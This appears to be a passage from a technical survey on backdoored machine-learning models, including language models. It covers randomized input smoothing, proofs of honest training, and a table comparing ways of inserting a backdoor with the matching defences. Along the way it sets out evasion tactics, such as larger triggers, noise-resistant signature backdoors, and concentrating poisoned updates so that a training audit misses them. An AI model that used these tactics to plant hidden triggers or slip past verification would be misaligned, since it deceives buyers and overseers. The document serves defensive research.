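
Input smoothing is a simpler way to neutralise a trigger without looking for it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers:

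smoothed answer at x = average of h(x + noise of size σ)

If a trigger changes the input by much less than σ, the smoothed model's averages with and without it are nearly the same, whatever the attacker did to the model h. The smoothed model also stays accurate as long as the true answers change gradually from one input to the next.

The defender must therefore know roughly how large the trigger can be. If σ is too small, the backdoor still works, and if σ is too large, the model becomes inaccurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. The signature backdoor can also include an error-correcting code so that a signature survives some noise.

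Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate another weakness of smoothing with a model that screens tax returns for fraud. Its developer might sell small wording changes that get a fraudulent return approved, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Smoothing can help with that. But the developer might instead make the model approve every return that resembles those of people on a secret list. All the nearby answers would then be wrong, and so would their average. The line method avoids this problem because it uses random points from the whole range of inputs.

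Smoothing suits images and numerical data, which a defender can change slightly, but a prompt has no equivalent of making pixels slightly brighter. A defender could delete or replace words at random, but the proof doesn't cover that, and a replacement that changed the year in a prompt, for example, might spoil a legitimate request.

### Proofs of honest training

Verified training aims to prevent a dishonest developer from inserting the backdoor. The developer supplies evidence that they ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. To rule out the random-number backdoor, the evidence must also cover how they drew the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: the buyer supplies the numbers, the developer proves that they drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They add that verification suits a buyer who only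 rents computing power. It is much harder when the developer also provides the expertise and chooses the procedure.

The strongest evidence would be a zero-knowledge proof, which the buyer can check without seeing the data or the weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), researchers until recently considered such proofs impractical for training large networks, and most early work covered simple models such as decision trees. The proofs do reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret.

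*zkDL* (2023) cut the time to under a second per training update for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 10 billion weights could need up to 17 minutes per update, or about three years for 100,000 updates.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that gives a weaker guarantee so that it can run faster. The software records a fingerprint of the data and the weights at every update, in a signed chain that is hard to alter afterwards. It also reruns about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that the results match. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long as usual.

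In their tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison the model effectively. If the reruns were the only way to expose an undeclared update, 250 such updates would give about a 92% chance of detection. But the tests spread the extra data evenly over the training run. An attacker who packed it into ten updates would face only about a 10% chance of detection, although it is unclear whether so few updates could plant a lasting backdoor. The fast version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and assumes that the developer can't forge or alter it.

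Liu and Sharma's verifier has the model's complete starting state, including its random weights. It can rule out the random-number backdoor only if it also chose the random numbers or checked how the developer drew them. As with a reproducible build, a valid record also doesn't show that the declared data are harmless.

For language models, this is still the most practical of the proposed safeguards, though the largest open models have hundreds of times as many weights as those tested. It also needs the developer's cooperation from the start of training, so a buyer can't apply it to a finished model.

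### Results for each way in

The table compares the strongest results for each way of inserting a backdoor. Smoothing and removal without detection don't depend on how the backdoor was inserted, so they could help against any method in the table where their conditions hold.

| Way in | Strongest result for the attacker | Strongest result for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples that pair triggers with the payload | Backdoors have survived further training in experiments, but no proof keeps the trigger rule secret | A defender can learn the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used (Kaneko) |
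| Poisoned examples with correct labels | The trigger can look exactly like a natural feature (Khaddaj and colleagues) | Detection with a guarantee, if the trigger is the strongest feature in the data (Khaddaj and colleagues) |
| Random numbers used in training | No efficient test finds the backdoor in certain shallow networks (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues); even unlimited computing barely helps for certain deep ones (Bogdanov and colleagues) | A proof of honest training, if it covers how the developer drew the numbers |
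| Edited weights | No efficient test reliably tells a backdoored image classifier from a copy with added noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | A hash check against a trusted original, or a training record that the final weights must match (Liu and Sharma) |
| A signature check added to the model | No efficient tester can find a trigger by querying the model, whatever the classifier (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Reading the weights may reveal the check, and smoothing can block triggers of known, small size |
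| A scrambled network | No efficient test of the weights finds the backdoor (Kalavasis and colleagues), and no efficient monitor can reliably flag the trigger for circuits in general (Christiano and colleagues) | Removal without detection, if the true task is nearly linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) |
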